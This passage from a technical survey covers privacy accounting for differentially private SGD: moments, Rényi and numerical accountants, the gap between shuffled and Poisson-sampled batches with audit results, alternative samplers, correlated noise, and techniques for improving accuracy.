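The losses of successive steps add up, so the accountant needs the probability that their sum is large. Abadi and colleagues bound it with log moments. For a positive number λ, the log moment of a step is

α(λ) = ln E[exp(λ · loss)],

where E is the average over outputs on D. The accountant takes the largest value over all neighbouring datasets, in both directions. A large λ gives more weight to rare outputs with a high loss.

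The log moment of a training run is at most the sum of its steps' worst-case log moments. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and because each step draws fresh noise, the average of that product is at most the product of the steps' worst-case averages. Taking the logarithm turns the product back into a sum. The bound holds even though each gradient in training depends on the earlier noisy updates.

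To convert the total into ε and δ, the accountant uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average. The chance that the loss reaches ε is the chance that exp(λ · loss) reaches exp(λε), which is at most exp(α(λ)) / exp(λε). Every λ gives a valid bound, so the accountant picks the best:

δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

Abadi and colleagues worked through an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At λ = 19, each step has a log moment of about 0.00124, or 12.4 over 10,000 steps. With ε = 1.26, the bound on δ is exp(12.4 − 19 × 1.26), just under 10⁻⁵. At λ = 5 or λ = 32, the bound would be several hundred times larger.

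The moments accountant therefore gives ε = 1.26 after 100 epochs, whereas strong composition gives 9.34 and simple addition gives well over 100. After 400 epochs, the moments accountant gives 2.55 and strong composition gives 24.22. The batches, noise and finished model are the same in each comparison, so the smaller ε comes only from a tighter proof. For the 100-epoch run, this lowers the limit on an attacker's true positive rate, at a 1% false positive rate, from nearly 100% to about 3.5%.

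In the example, taking four times as many steps roughly doubled ε. This agrees with a theorem of Abadi and colleagues that a σ proportional to q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The theorem holds only for small enough ε and leaves its constants unspecified, so software calculates the log moments numerically instead.

### Rényi and concentrated differential privacy

Abadi and colleagues used log moments only inside their accountant and reported ε and δ at the end. Mironov turned them into a privacy definition of their own, Rényi differential privacy. It limits the Rényi divergence between the output distributions P and Q on neighbouring datasets, which for an order k above 1 is

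D_k(P‖Q) = ln E_Q[(P/Q)^k] / (k − 1).

At order k = λ + 1, the Rényi divergence is the log moment α(λ) divided by λ, so Rényi DP and the moments accountant carry the same information. Rényi DP is easier to use when a run combines several kinds of private computation. In the 2016 experiments on MNIST, a noisy analysis of the images came before DP-SGD, and an accountant can add the Rényi bounds for both stages at each order and convert the total to (ε, δ) once. Rényi DP is also strictly stronger than (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and a finite Rényi bound rules out catastrophic failures.

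Around the same time, Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke proposed zero-concentrated differential privacy in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). It uses a single number, ρ, and requires the divergence to be at most ρk at every order k. Gaussian noise without sampling meets this bound exactly, with ρ = 1/(2σ²), and the values of ρ add over steps. The definition suits DP-SGD less well because amplification by sampling fades at high orders, where the rare batches that contain the record dominate the average. Since one value of ρ must cover all orders, it loses much of the benefit of sampling at low orders. Rényi DP can keep that benefit because it bounds each order separately.

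The weak point of both definitions is the conversion back to ε and δ. Mironov's rule turns a divergence of r at order k into

ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(k − 1),

which matches the moments accountant. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) derives a tighter rule, which subtracts ln(k)/(k − 1) + ln(k/(k − 1)) from that value. Applied to the 10,000-step run, with the order chosen afresh, it lowers ε from 1.26 to about 1.04, again with no change to the training. Shahab Asoodeh and colleagues later found the best possible conversion from a single order. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) provides computer-checked proofs of all three rules, which removes one possible source of error in a reported ε.

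Even an ideal conversion from Rényi differential privacy to a trade-off curve loses some information. Gomez and colleagues measured how much two ways of reporting privacy exaggerate an attacker's success against a published image classifier. For each, they found the smallest reduction in both of the attacker's error rates that would bring the exact trade-off curve down to the reported one. The reduction was 20.8 percentage points for the full set of Rényi values and 0.1 points for Gaussian differential privacy. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that the usual restriction to orders above 1 causes some of this kind of loss, because orders between 0 and 1 also carry information, even for plain Gaussian noise.

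### Gaussian differential privacy and its approximation

Gaussian differential privacy describes the whole trade-off function with a single number, μ. Without sampling, each step of DP-SGD has μ = 1/σ, and T steps together have exactly μ = √T/σ. *Edgeworth Accountant* (2022) confirms this for 1,500 Gaussian mechanisms with σ = 80, where the Gaussian curve matches the exact one.

With sampling, a single step no longer has a Gaussian trade-off function. The central limit theorem offers a way round this, because a sum of many small, independent losses approaches a normal distribution. For Poisson sampling, the limit is

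μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The 10,000-step run has μ ≈ 0.25, or ε ≈ 0.94 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The formula takes seconds to apply, but it gives an approximation, not an upper bound. Gopi and colleagues found that it significantly understated ε in a run with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, while Rényi accounting significantly overstated it. When sampling is rare and noise is low, most steps reveal almost nothing about a record and a few reveal a lot. The privacy loss summed over all steps then converges slowly to a normal distribution, especially in the far tail, which determines ε when δ is tiny.

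An understated ε is the more serious error, because the developer would promise protection that the run does not provide. The fault lies in the approximation, not in Gaussian differential privacy. Gomez and colleagues avoid it by computing the exact trade-off function numerically, then finding the smallest μ whose curve never indicates more privacy than the exact one. The resulting guarantee is valid for any number of steps. They found that it describes DP-SGD's privacy almost completely if σ is at least 2 and the run has at least 400 steps.

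### Computing the whole distribution

Numerical accountants calculate the distribution of the total privacy loss directly, to within a small error that the user can set, instead of using moments or a normal approximation. The calculation has four stages.

1. Work out the distribution of the loss for one step, which depends only on q and σ.
2. Cut off its extreme tails and round the remaining values to a fine grid.
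3. Combine T copies to get the distribution of the sum. The fast Fourier transform makes this quick, because adding independent losses corresponds to multiplying their transforms.
4. Read off δ for any ε as the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − Y)), where Y is the total loss on D.

Antti Koskela, Joonas Jälkö and Antti Honkela proposed using the Fourier transform to calculate privacy guarantees in 2020. In *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021), Koskela and Honkela extended the method to runs that mix different mechanisms and analysed all the sources of numerical error.

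The calculation was still slow for long training runs, which range from about 1,000 to 300,000 steps. Gopi and colleagues shifted the rounded values to keep their average correct, so that the rounding errors of different steps largely cancel. A coarser grid is then accurate enough, and the running time for T steps grows with √T instead of T^1.5. Their program returns upper and lower bounds on the true ε, and the gap between them shows how much accuracy is left to gain. It does not accept values of δ below 10⁻¹⁰, where ordinary computer arithmetic becomes unreliable.

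Ponomareva and colleagues compare Rényi and numerical accounting for a training run with a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The last row of the table gives the central-limit formula's result for the same run.

| Accountant | ε after 1 epoch | ε after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi | 1.2 | 4.95 |
| Numerical | 0.59 | 4.62 |
| Central-limit approximation | 0.37 | 4.48 |

The choice of accountant matters most for short runs, such as brief fine-tuning. After one epoch, Rényi accounting gives twice the true privacy cost, and the approximation underestimates it by more than a third. After 100 epochs, all three are within about 7% of the numerical result.

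By 2025, researchers had largely settled on numerical accountants for DP-SGD. Gomez and colleagues treat the results of these accountants as exact up to rounding. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) lists several versions based on the Fourier transform, many with open-source code, and a newer saddle-point method that uses an analytical formula instead. Google's open-source accounting library and the program by Gopi and colleagues at Microsoft both compute privacy loss distributions, and *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026) adapts the Microsoft method to other kinds of noise. Rényi accounting is still valid, and many older results depend on it. A published ε should therefore come with the name of the accountant, since values from 2018 and 2026 can differ for identical training.

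### Does it help to hide the intermediate models?

All these accountants assume that the attacker sees the noisy sum from every step, because the usual proof covers a mechanism that publishes them all (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable DP-SGD*). Under that assumption, better accounting could barely lower the computed ε, because audits in which the attacker sees every step and controls the dataset already come close to it. But most developers publish only the last model, so the true guarantee could be stronger.

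In 2018, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proved that releasing only the final model can lower the privacy cost of a single epoch of training with a smooth convex loss. Later proofs covered many epochs for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere like a bowl. With these losses, each update pulls two runs whose training data differ in one record closer together, and fresh noise masks the remaining difference. The privacy cost therefore levels off as training continues, whereas the standard accountant's ε grows without limit. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so these proofs do not apply to it.

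*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) showed that no such gain can hold for every loss function. An attacker who saw all the steps would calculate the privacy loss of each and add them up. The paper constructs a non-convex loss whose gradients compute this sum during training. At each step, the gradient function reads the latest noisy value from the model's parameter, calculates the privacy loss of that value, and adds it to a running total stored in the parameter's higher digits, which the noise rarely changes. Clipping does not prevent this, because each example in the batch contributes only a small share of the update. The last model therefore contains the total privacy loss for the whole run.

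To check the construction, Annamalai trained 5,000 models with an extra record and 5,000 without it, and averaged the results of five such audits. For ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, the leakage from the last model alone matched the standard accountant's prediction for all the models from a run together. These point estimates agree with the theory but have no confidence limits. The counterexample rules out a general theorem that gives DP-SGD a better bound when only the last model is released, but it leaves open whether the losses used in practice have some property that would allow one.

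*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), by Tudor Cebere, Aurélien Bellet and Nicolas Papernot, suggests that whether hiding the intermediate models protects privacy depends on the batch size. If batches are large relative to the variance of the noise, hiding the models gives no protection in their worst-case setting. With small batches, the leakage they measured levelled off below the accountant's bound, although it did not shrink towards zero as it can with convex losses. They criticise Annamalai's result for overlooking this case. But their evidence for small batches comes from particular attacks, and a better attack might reveal more leakage.

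Without a theorem, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, propose an estimate. They assume that the loss is linear, so that a record's gradient is the same at every step. The last model then depends on the record only through the number of batches it entered. With C = 1, the attacker has to distinguish

Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T),

where the binomial term counts those batches. In the 10,000-step run, the record contributes about 100, against total noise with a standard deviation of 4 × √10,000 = 400. The ratio gives μ ≈ 0.25, almost the same as when the attacker sees everything, so hiding the models would gain hardly anything. The estimate improves on the standard one mainly when σ is small. An attacker who sees every step can then pick out the few in which the record left a clear trace, but one who sees only the total has to find it under the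 noise of all the steps.

The difference was large when they fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model from 2024, on a set of conversations. Model quality was similar at all three batch sizes.

| Batch size | Standard ε | Estimate for the last model | Lower bound from an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The standard ε more than triples as the batches shrink, while the estimate and the audit barely change. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the privacy loss measured by attacks on the last model also stayed below the estimate, even when the attacker chose the other training data. The audit came close to the estimate when all the other gradients were zero, so the estimate at least describes the attacks known at the time well.

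Steinke and colleagues do not present it as a guarantee, and they constructed cases in which it fails. In one, a regulariser (an extra term in the loss that depends only on the parameters) removes slightly more of the noise than of the record's signal. In another, specially designed data makes the last model encode the whole run, much as Annamalai's loss does. Both cases are artificial, but a differential privacy guarantee has to cover them.

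These results give limited support to the argument that an ε above 10 may be acceptable because the attacker never sees the intermediate models. The argument is plausible for small batches with little noise, but weak for large batches or heavy noise, where even the estimate shows little benefit from hiding those models. A developer can use the estimate before training to predict the result of an audit, but only the standard accountant's ε is proven.

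## How batches are drawn, and the gap between shuffling and Poisson sampling

The usual accountants for DP-SGD assume Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with probability q. Most training code instead shuffles the data and cuts them into batches of equal size, so every record enters exactly one batch per epoch. In a 2016 passage quoted in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024), Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that they permuted and partitioned the data in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many later developers also shuffled and reported the ε for Poisson sampling, a practice that Ponomareva and colleagues call common but inaccurate.

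Shuffling suits the hardware better than Poisson sampling does. A dataset too large for memory sits on disk, where reading records in sequence is fast and fetching scattered ones is slow. Poisson batches also vary in size, while Google's TPU chips need inputs of a fixed shape, some compilers rebuild the program whenever the shape changes, and training on many chips requires a batch that divides evenly among them. Ordinary training pipelines already shuffle, so a team that adds clipping and noise to one usually keeps its shuffled batches.

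### Why fixed batches reveal more

Suppose each record adds a number between −1 and 1 to its batch's sum. Alice's record adds 1, everyone else's adds −1, and each batch has 100 records. Before noise, the sums for four shuffled batches might be −100, −100, −98 and −100. If an empty record, which adds 0, replaces Alice's, they become −100, −100, −99 and −100. One batch stands out in both cases. An attacker who can identify it only has to decide whether its sum is −98 or −99, as if nobody had shuffled the data.

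Under Poisson sampling, the other records enter each batch independently of Alice's. An attacker who knew which of them were in each batch could subtract their contributions, but would still have to distinguish 0, 0, 1, 0 (her record is in the third batch) from 0, 0, 0, 0 (her record is absent) through the noise. Over thousands of batches, some noisy sums will be high by chance, so the one that contains her record is hard to pick out.

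Chua and colleagues used this example to prove a lower bound on ε for shuffling. They analysed a simplified mechanism, adaptive batch linear queries, which publishes a noisy sum of vectors for every batch. Each record in the batch contributes one vector of length at most 1, which may depend on the sums already published. DP-SGD is post-processing of this mechanism, with clipped gradients as the vectors.

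For any set of outputs S, differential privacy requires δ to be at least P(S) − e^ε · Q(S), where P and Q are the probabilities with and without Alice's record. Chua and colleagues chose the outputs in which the largest batch sum exceeds a threshold c. After a shift that sets the ordinary batches to zero, her batch is centred on 2 if her record is present and on 1 if it is not. For T batches,

P(S) = 1 − Φ((c − 2)/σ) · Φ(c/σ)^(T−1),

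where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Q(S) has 1 in place of 2. Trying many values of c gives the best lower limit.

For one epoch of 10,000 batches with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling and above 10.99 under shuffling. Taking the batches in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling barely lowers ε here. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 under Poisson sampling and above 0.26 under shuffling. The formula for amplification by sampling gives a rough check on the Poisson figure at σ = 0.5. With q = 1/10,000, it reduces an ε of 11 to ln(1 + (e^11 − 1)/10,000) ≈ 1.94.

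Poisson sampling is sometimes less private than shuffling. When ε is large enough, it has a higher δ than even a fixed order, because a record can enter several batches in one epoch by chance. The privacy loss computed for Poisson sampling can therefore overestimate or underestimate that of a shuffled run.

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues extended the lower limits to several epochs. If the program shuffles once and reuses that order, Alice's record is in the same position in every epoch, and the attacker can combine the evidence across epochs. The lower limit for E epochs at noise σ is the same as for one epoch at σ/√E, so 16 epochs at σ = 2 have the same lower limit as one epoch at σ = 0.5. Reshuffling before every epoch stops the record from keeping a fixed position, but in their experiments this method still needed considerably more noise than Poisson sampling at the same ε.

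A developer who has trained a model with shuffled batches can claim the guarantee for a fixed order, because shuffling never makes privacy worse. Over E epochs, this guarantee is Gaussian differential privacy with μ = √E/σ. For a run of 100 epochs with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, μ is 2.5, so ε is about 13 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With Poisson sampling, ε would be about 1. The true value for the shuffled run could be far below 13, but the general theorems on shuffling that Chua and colleagues tried often gave no improvement on the fixed-order bound.

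### Auditing shuffled training

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the gap by attacking shuffled training. Their attacker could see the model after every step and choose the gradient of a target record, but did not know which batch contained the record. For each batch in an epoch, the attacker calculated how likely the observed outputs would be if the target were in that batch, then averaged these likelihoods. The attacker divided this average by the same average for an empty record to get a score for the epoch, then multiplied the epoch scores to get a score for the whole run.

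They gave the attacker three levels of power:

- A "natural" attacker inserts only the target's gradient and leaves all others as they are.
- A "partially informed" attacker also replaces the last gradient in every other batch with one that points the opposite way from the target's.
- A "worst-case" attacker supplies every gradient. This would ruin the model, but the privacy guarantee has to hold against it.

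For the worst-case attacker, they audited a simplified mechanism that adds up numbers instead of training a network. With 100 batches in one epoch and σ = 1, they measured an ε of 4.01, while the Poisson accountant gives 0.73. Given enough runs, the audits reached the lower bounds proved by Chua and colleagues but did not exceed them, which suggests that those bounds may be close to the true values.

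They then applied the same test to 101 settings of noise, batches and epochs from two published projects. One was a 2022 study of private image classifiers by Soham De and colleagues, who stated that they shuffled but reported guarantees for Poisson sampling. The other was the language-model work of Li and colleagues, whose code used a shuffling data loader. About two-thirds of the settings had a substantial gap. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset.

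| Dataset | Task | Stated ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | images | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 | images | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 | text | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI | text | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat | text | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI | text | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The largest gap, for MNLI, is more than fourfold. The language-model settings have the widest gaps, probably because their noise multipliers are below 1. These results show that the stated guarantees were wrong for shuffled training with those settings. They don't measure how much the published models leak, because the audit replaced the real gradients with artificial ones.

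Annamalai and colleagues also audited real networks, using the partially informed attacker. They trained a small image classifier on 10,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers from the FMNIST dataset and collected a million observations for each setting. At a stated ε of 1, they measured an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. With batches of 100, they measured 4.66 at a stated ε of 2 and 5.78 at a stated ε of 4.

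The 0.96 is weak evidence that larger batches are safe. Annamalai and colleagues suspect that the untouched gradients in a large batch blur the attacker's score, and that about a billion observations might reveal a larger gap. They also chose the threshold that gave the highest ε using the same runs on which they measured ε. This is common in audits, but it means the stated 95% confidence is not strictly valid. With a million observations, that choice is unlikely to explain a result more than three times the stated value.

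With the natural attacker, the measured ε never exceeded the stated one. Annamalai and colleagues note that the gaps often appear only with small batches and strong attackers. So although their evidence shows that the Poisson ε is not a valid differential privacy guarantee for shuffled training, it does not show that a realistic attacker learns more from the trained model than that ε allows.

Some data loaders do not shuffle properly. When a dataset is too large for memory, the loader may mix records only within a small buffer, so a record near the start of the file can only enter an early batch. Other code cuts the file into batches and then shuffles the batches, so neighbouring records always stay together and can reveal which batch contains the target. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code for ordinary, non-private training and found this second mistake in about 290 files, 2.6%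 of those that matched.

At a stated ε of 0.1, full shuffling gave a measured ε of 0.09. Shuffling with a buffer of 1,000 records in a dataset of 10,000 gave 0.29, and batching before shuffling gave 1.00, ten times the stated value. The relative differences shrink as the stated ε grows, partly because full shuffling also leaks more than stated. At a stated ε of 0.4, full shuffling gave 1.61 and batching before shuffling gave 3.06 in the same test.

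### Poisson sampling in batches of fixed size

The most direct fix is to use Poisson sampling, as the proof assumes, and adapt the batches to the hardware. Chua and colleagues introduced truncated Poisson sampling for this purpose in *Scalable DP-SGD*. The developer sets a maximum batch size, and the program pads smaller batches with zero-weight dummy examples and removes random records from larger ones. To avoid fetching scattered records during training, the program can prepare the batches beforehand on many machines. The machines randomly choose which batches each record will enter, then group the records by batch number.

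Drawing a fixed-size batch at random for each step, without dummy examples, would not solve the problem, because the other records would again reveal whether the target had taken one of the places. Christian Lebeda and colleagues showed in 2024 that this method also gives weaker privacy than Poisson sampling.

Padding does not affect privacy because it adds nothing to the sum. Truncation does, so Chua and colleagues added a term to δ:

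T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[a batch exceeds the maximum].

A high enough maximum makes this term negligible but requires processing more dummy examples. The standard deviation of a batch's size is roughly the square root of its mean, so the proportion of extra examples is small for large batches. A maximum nine standard deviations above the mean adds 28% to a mean batch size of 1,024, but only 3.5% to one of 65,536.

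Chua and colleagues tested truncated Poisson sampling on 46 million online advertising records from the company Criteo, using a model that predicted clicks. At the same σ, it was about as accurate as shuffling. When they added the extra noise that their lower limits require for shuffling, shuffling was less accurate than Poisson sampling at small ε and slightly more accurate at large ε. Correct accounting would require at least that much noise, so shuffling could do no better than this. Developers who reported Poisson guarantees for shuffled models could have used truncated Poisson sampling with almost no loss of accuracy, at least on this task.

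*VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model with a billion parameters, describes the method at a much larger scale. The team trained the model from scratch for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of about 518,000 sequences. They sampled within the data loader instead of preparing batches in advance, and saw no significant slowdown. Padding made up less than 2% of each batch. Correct sampling mattered because the noise multiplier was only 0.61, close to the 0.5 at which Chua and colleagues found a more than fivefold gap for shuffling.

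When a batch is full, removing Alice's record lets another take its place, so the sum can change by two clipped gradients instead of one. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, counts this doubled sensitivity only for steps in which truncation can occur, weighted by their probability. The developer can then set the expected batch size closer to the maximum, so less padding is needed. Under add-or-remove adjacency, though not under zero-out adjacency, his guarantee depends on the size of the dataset, which makes it harder to combine with other private computations.

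Poisson accounting also assumes that nobody learns the batch sizes. This is usually safe when one company trains on its own servers, but a server that combines updates from many phones can count the messages. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) proposes adding a random number of dummy records to every batch, so that an observer sees only the total. Truncation then no longer doubles the sensitivity, because the proof can treat a missing person as one more dummy instead of as another person's record. In the paper's tests, the masking increased the privacy loss by less than 1% when the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which is about 100 for an average batch of 10,000.

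### Using each record a fixed number of times

With Poisson sampling, about 37% of records enter no batch during one epoch's worth of steps, which hurts accuracy when there is little or no noise. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that uses every record exactly once per epoch by assigning each one independently to a random batch. Placing one record doesn't displace another, so the positions of the other records reveal nothing about which batch it is in.

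An engineer can build this on top of an existing shuffler by drawing random batch sizes from the right distribution and cutting the shuffled data into batches of those sizes. Because the sizes vary, fixed-shape hardware needs padding and truncation here too. Chua and colleagues proved that the method is at least as private as shuffling for every ε and σ. Its privacy was also similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling in most of the settings they calculated, although neither is better in all cases.

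Privacy accounting was difficult because the steps are no longer independent. A record that has entered one batch cannot enter another in the same epoch, so the usual composition methods do not apply. Chua and colleagues estimated δ by simulating many outputs, but their confidence limits became too wide when δ was below about 10⁻⁷.

Random allocation generalises the idea by using each record in exactly k of the t steps, chosen at random. For k = 1, the attacker's evidence is the average of t likelihood ratios, one for each step that could have included the record. An accountant must therefore add likelihood ratios, whereas ordinary composition adds their logarithms. The fast Fourier transform needs an evenly spaced grid, which would be impractically large because the ratios cover such a wide range. In *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, Feldman and Shenfeld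 (2026) use a grid whose spacing doubles each time the ratio doubles, and apply the transform separately within each evenly spaced range. In one demanding case, an accurate calculation typically took more than an hour with their earlier method and 0.012 seconds with the new one. The new method gives a proven upper limit on the privacy loss without simulation, which removes the main practical objection to random allocation.

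Feldman and Shenfeld report that, with Gaussian noise, random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings. Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, explain why less randomness can improve privacy. When there is little noise, a record's privacy loss depends mainly on how many batches it enters. In a Poisson run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, the average record enters 100 batches, but about one in a thousand enters more than 130, and these records determine the guarantee. Random allocation avoids this variation by using every record the same number of times.

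Across more than 60 realistic settings, Dong and Özgür found that random allocation needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling. The advantage disappeared when the noise was heavy. Their figures come from simulation and need an extra verification step to become a formal guarantee.

A developer cannot assume that Poisson accounting covers a new sampler, because privacy depends on the details of the sampling scheme. Dong and Özgür show that, with little noise, using each record once per epoch is less private than choosing its k steps freely from the whole run. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a record's appearances tend to occur together. With four steps, this scheme exceeds the Poisson bound by a factor of 3.4, even though each record has the same chance of entering each batch.

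### Correlated noise

Another approach gives up the privacy benefit of random batches and instead correlates the noise across steps. The parameters depend on the sum of all updates so far, so noise added at one step can partly cancel noise from earlier steps. DP-FTRL, which Peter Kairouz and colleagues introduced in 2021, works this way. Matrix factorization is a general method for choosing the correlations.

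In a simple version, the program draws independent noise z₁, z₂ and so on, and adds zₜ − 0.9zₜ₋₁ at step t, so 90% of each noise term cancels from the running total one step later. The attacker can use the same pattern to remove some of the noise, so each z must have a larger standard deviation. If each record is used only once, that standard deviation must be 1/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 times σ, the value needed with independent noise. After 10,000 steps, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 23σ, compared with 100σ for independent noise with the same privacy guarantee.

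In matrix form, let G be the list of clipped gradients, one row per step, and let A be the matrix that turns them into running totals. The developer writes A as a product BC, and the program releases

B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ,

where Z is independent Gaussian noise. C determines how strongly one record can affect the noisy quantity, and so how large Z must be. B determines how much noise reaches the running totals. The choice of B and C balances the two.

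This guarantee holds for data in any order, provided the developer limits how often each record is used and spaces those uses far enough apart. The method is therefore suitable for training on phones, where a central server cannot control which devices are available. It needs extra memory or computation because the program must keep or regenerate earlier noise, and each noise vector is as large as the model.

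Published comparisons had often favoured DP-SGD over DP-FTRL at small ε, where amplification by sampling helps most. Chua and colleagues pointed out that this result could change for shuffled DP-SGD once its privacy loss is computed correctly. Developers can also combine correlated noise with random batches. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) analyses this combination using balls-and-bins sampling, which outperformed Poisson sampling at every ε below 16 in one comparison. *DP-λCGD* (2026) found that the best noise was less strongly correlated when the batches were random, so the noise and the sampling method are best chosen together.

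Privacy accounting for this combination is less mature than for DP-SGD. The 2024 analysis relies on simulation. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) avoids simulation. It leaves methods based on the full privacy loss distribution to future work, although these are tighter for ordinary DP-SGD.

### What the software does

In 2024, Chua and colleagues described Opacus as one of the few DP-SGD libraries to offer Poisson sampling. Opacus's implementation works well only if the program can fetch any record quickly, such as when the whole dataset fits in memory. TensorFlow Privacy's function for calculating ε came with a reminder that the result assumes Poisson sampling, but users had to make sure their batches matched. Google's accounting library has since added support for the mixed distributions in Ganesh's analysis of truncated batches.

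*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes shuffling as the standard choice in practical deep learning systems. Adding a private optimiser to such a system changes the gradients but may leave the old data loader in place, so the developer has to check the loader's code, including the size of any shuffle buffer, before choosing an accountant.

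## Getting useful accuracy: batch size, public pretraining and scale

The sampler and the accountant determine how much noise a run needs, and how well the model learns depends on the length of that noise relative to the averaged gradient. DP-SGD adds independent noise to each of the d parameters, so the noise in an average over L examples has a typical length of σC√d/L. A network with 100 million parameters therefore receives noise ten times as long as one with a million. Clipping limits the averaged gradient to length C, whatever the size of the network.

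Larger batches help because the program adds noise once per batch and then divides it by the batch size L. They also raise the sampling rate, so σ must grow to keep the same guarantee. The table uses the central-limit formula to find the noise for a million records, 1,000 steps and a target of μ = 0.5.

| Batch size | σ | Noise length, 1 million parameters | Noise length, 100 million parameters |
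|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.43C | 4.3C |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.09C | 0.9C |
| 100,000 | 6.4 | 0.06C | 0.6C |

The formula understates the noise for the smallest batch, where each record is rarely sampled and σ is low, so the first tenfold increase helps even more than the table suggests. The second takes another ten times as much computation and shortens the noise vector by less than a third. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the batch size at which returns start to diminish grows roughly in proportion to N√(ε/T), for N records and T steps. Ordinary training has no comparable need for huge batches because, up to a certain size, halving the batch and doubling the number of steps gives about the same model. If the same were done in DP-SGD, it would add the full amount of noise to each smaller batch's gradient.

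### Better accuracy on images

In 2021, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh improved private image classifiers by passing each image through a scattering network, a fixed set of filters that needs no training, and using DP-SGD only to train the classifier on top. The filters leave less for the network to learn, and they add no privacy loss because they do not depend on the private data.

A year later, Soham De and colleagues trained a deep network from scratch with large batches and augmentation multiplicity. They averaged the gradients of several altered copies of each image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, and clipped that average. Each image still contributes only one clipped gradient, so the sensitivity stays at C and the noise does not grow. They also averaged the model's parameters over the course of training, which is post-processing. They reported 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared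 with 73% in 2016, when only part of the network was trained privately.

Wenxuan Bao and Vincent Bindschaedler compared the two methods in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*. The methods reached the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 without public data.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted features | 60.9% | 67.0% | 69.7% | 72.4% |
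| Large batches and augmentation | 56.8% | 62.9% | 69.5% | 78.7% |

Fixed, handcrafted filters work better under strong privacy, because the noise leaves little signal for learning new ones. At a larger ε, a network can learn better filters than these, but training is much slower. An epoch with augmentation multiplicity took 11 times as long as one with plain DP-SGD and 94 times as long as one with ordinary training.

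Later gains in this setting were mostly small. *Recycling Scraps* (Shejwalkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) reached 57.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 by continuing training from averages of earlier models in the same run. This was a relative gain of 2.7% over the method of De and colleagues, achieved without weakening the privacy guarantee.

### Which published gains held up

An accuracy gain of a point or two can easily be luck, because the added noise makes private training more variable. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds. At ε = 4, the best and worst runs were 5.6 percentage points apart, compared with 3.6 points without privacy.

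They also simulated a researcher who runs one method ten times with different seeds, reports the best three runs, and compares them with three ordinary runs of the same method. A common informal test counts a gain as real if the two averages differ by more than their combined standard deviations. At ε = 0.5, this test found a false improvement in 40% of the simulations, while a paired t-test did so in 19%. Picking seeds also undermines the privacy guarantee, which requires noise that an attacker cannot predict.

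Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 published techniques for private image classification that had each claimed record results. All 11 came close to their published results in the original settings. When they changed the dataset, the network or the privacy level, seven techniques kept their claimed advantage. The seven included large batches, handcrafted features, augmentation multiplicity and a change in the order of a network's layers, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.7% to 74.1% at ε = 8.

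The other four failed in different ways. An extra normalization layer raised accuracy by about one point, but not when combined with the new layer order. Automatic clipping was no more accurate than ordinary clipping, though it did remove a setting to tune, as intended. Fine-tuning only the first and last layers of a pretrained network was no better than fine-tuning the last layer alone. A version of ghost clipping gave 95.1% on one pretrained network, where ordinary clipping gave 97.3%. Both methods should produce the same update, so a difference this large suggests that the two programs differed in some other way.

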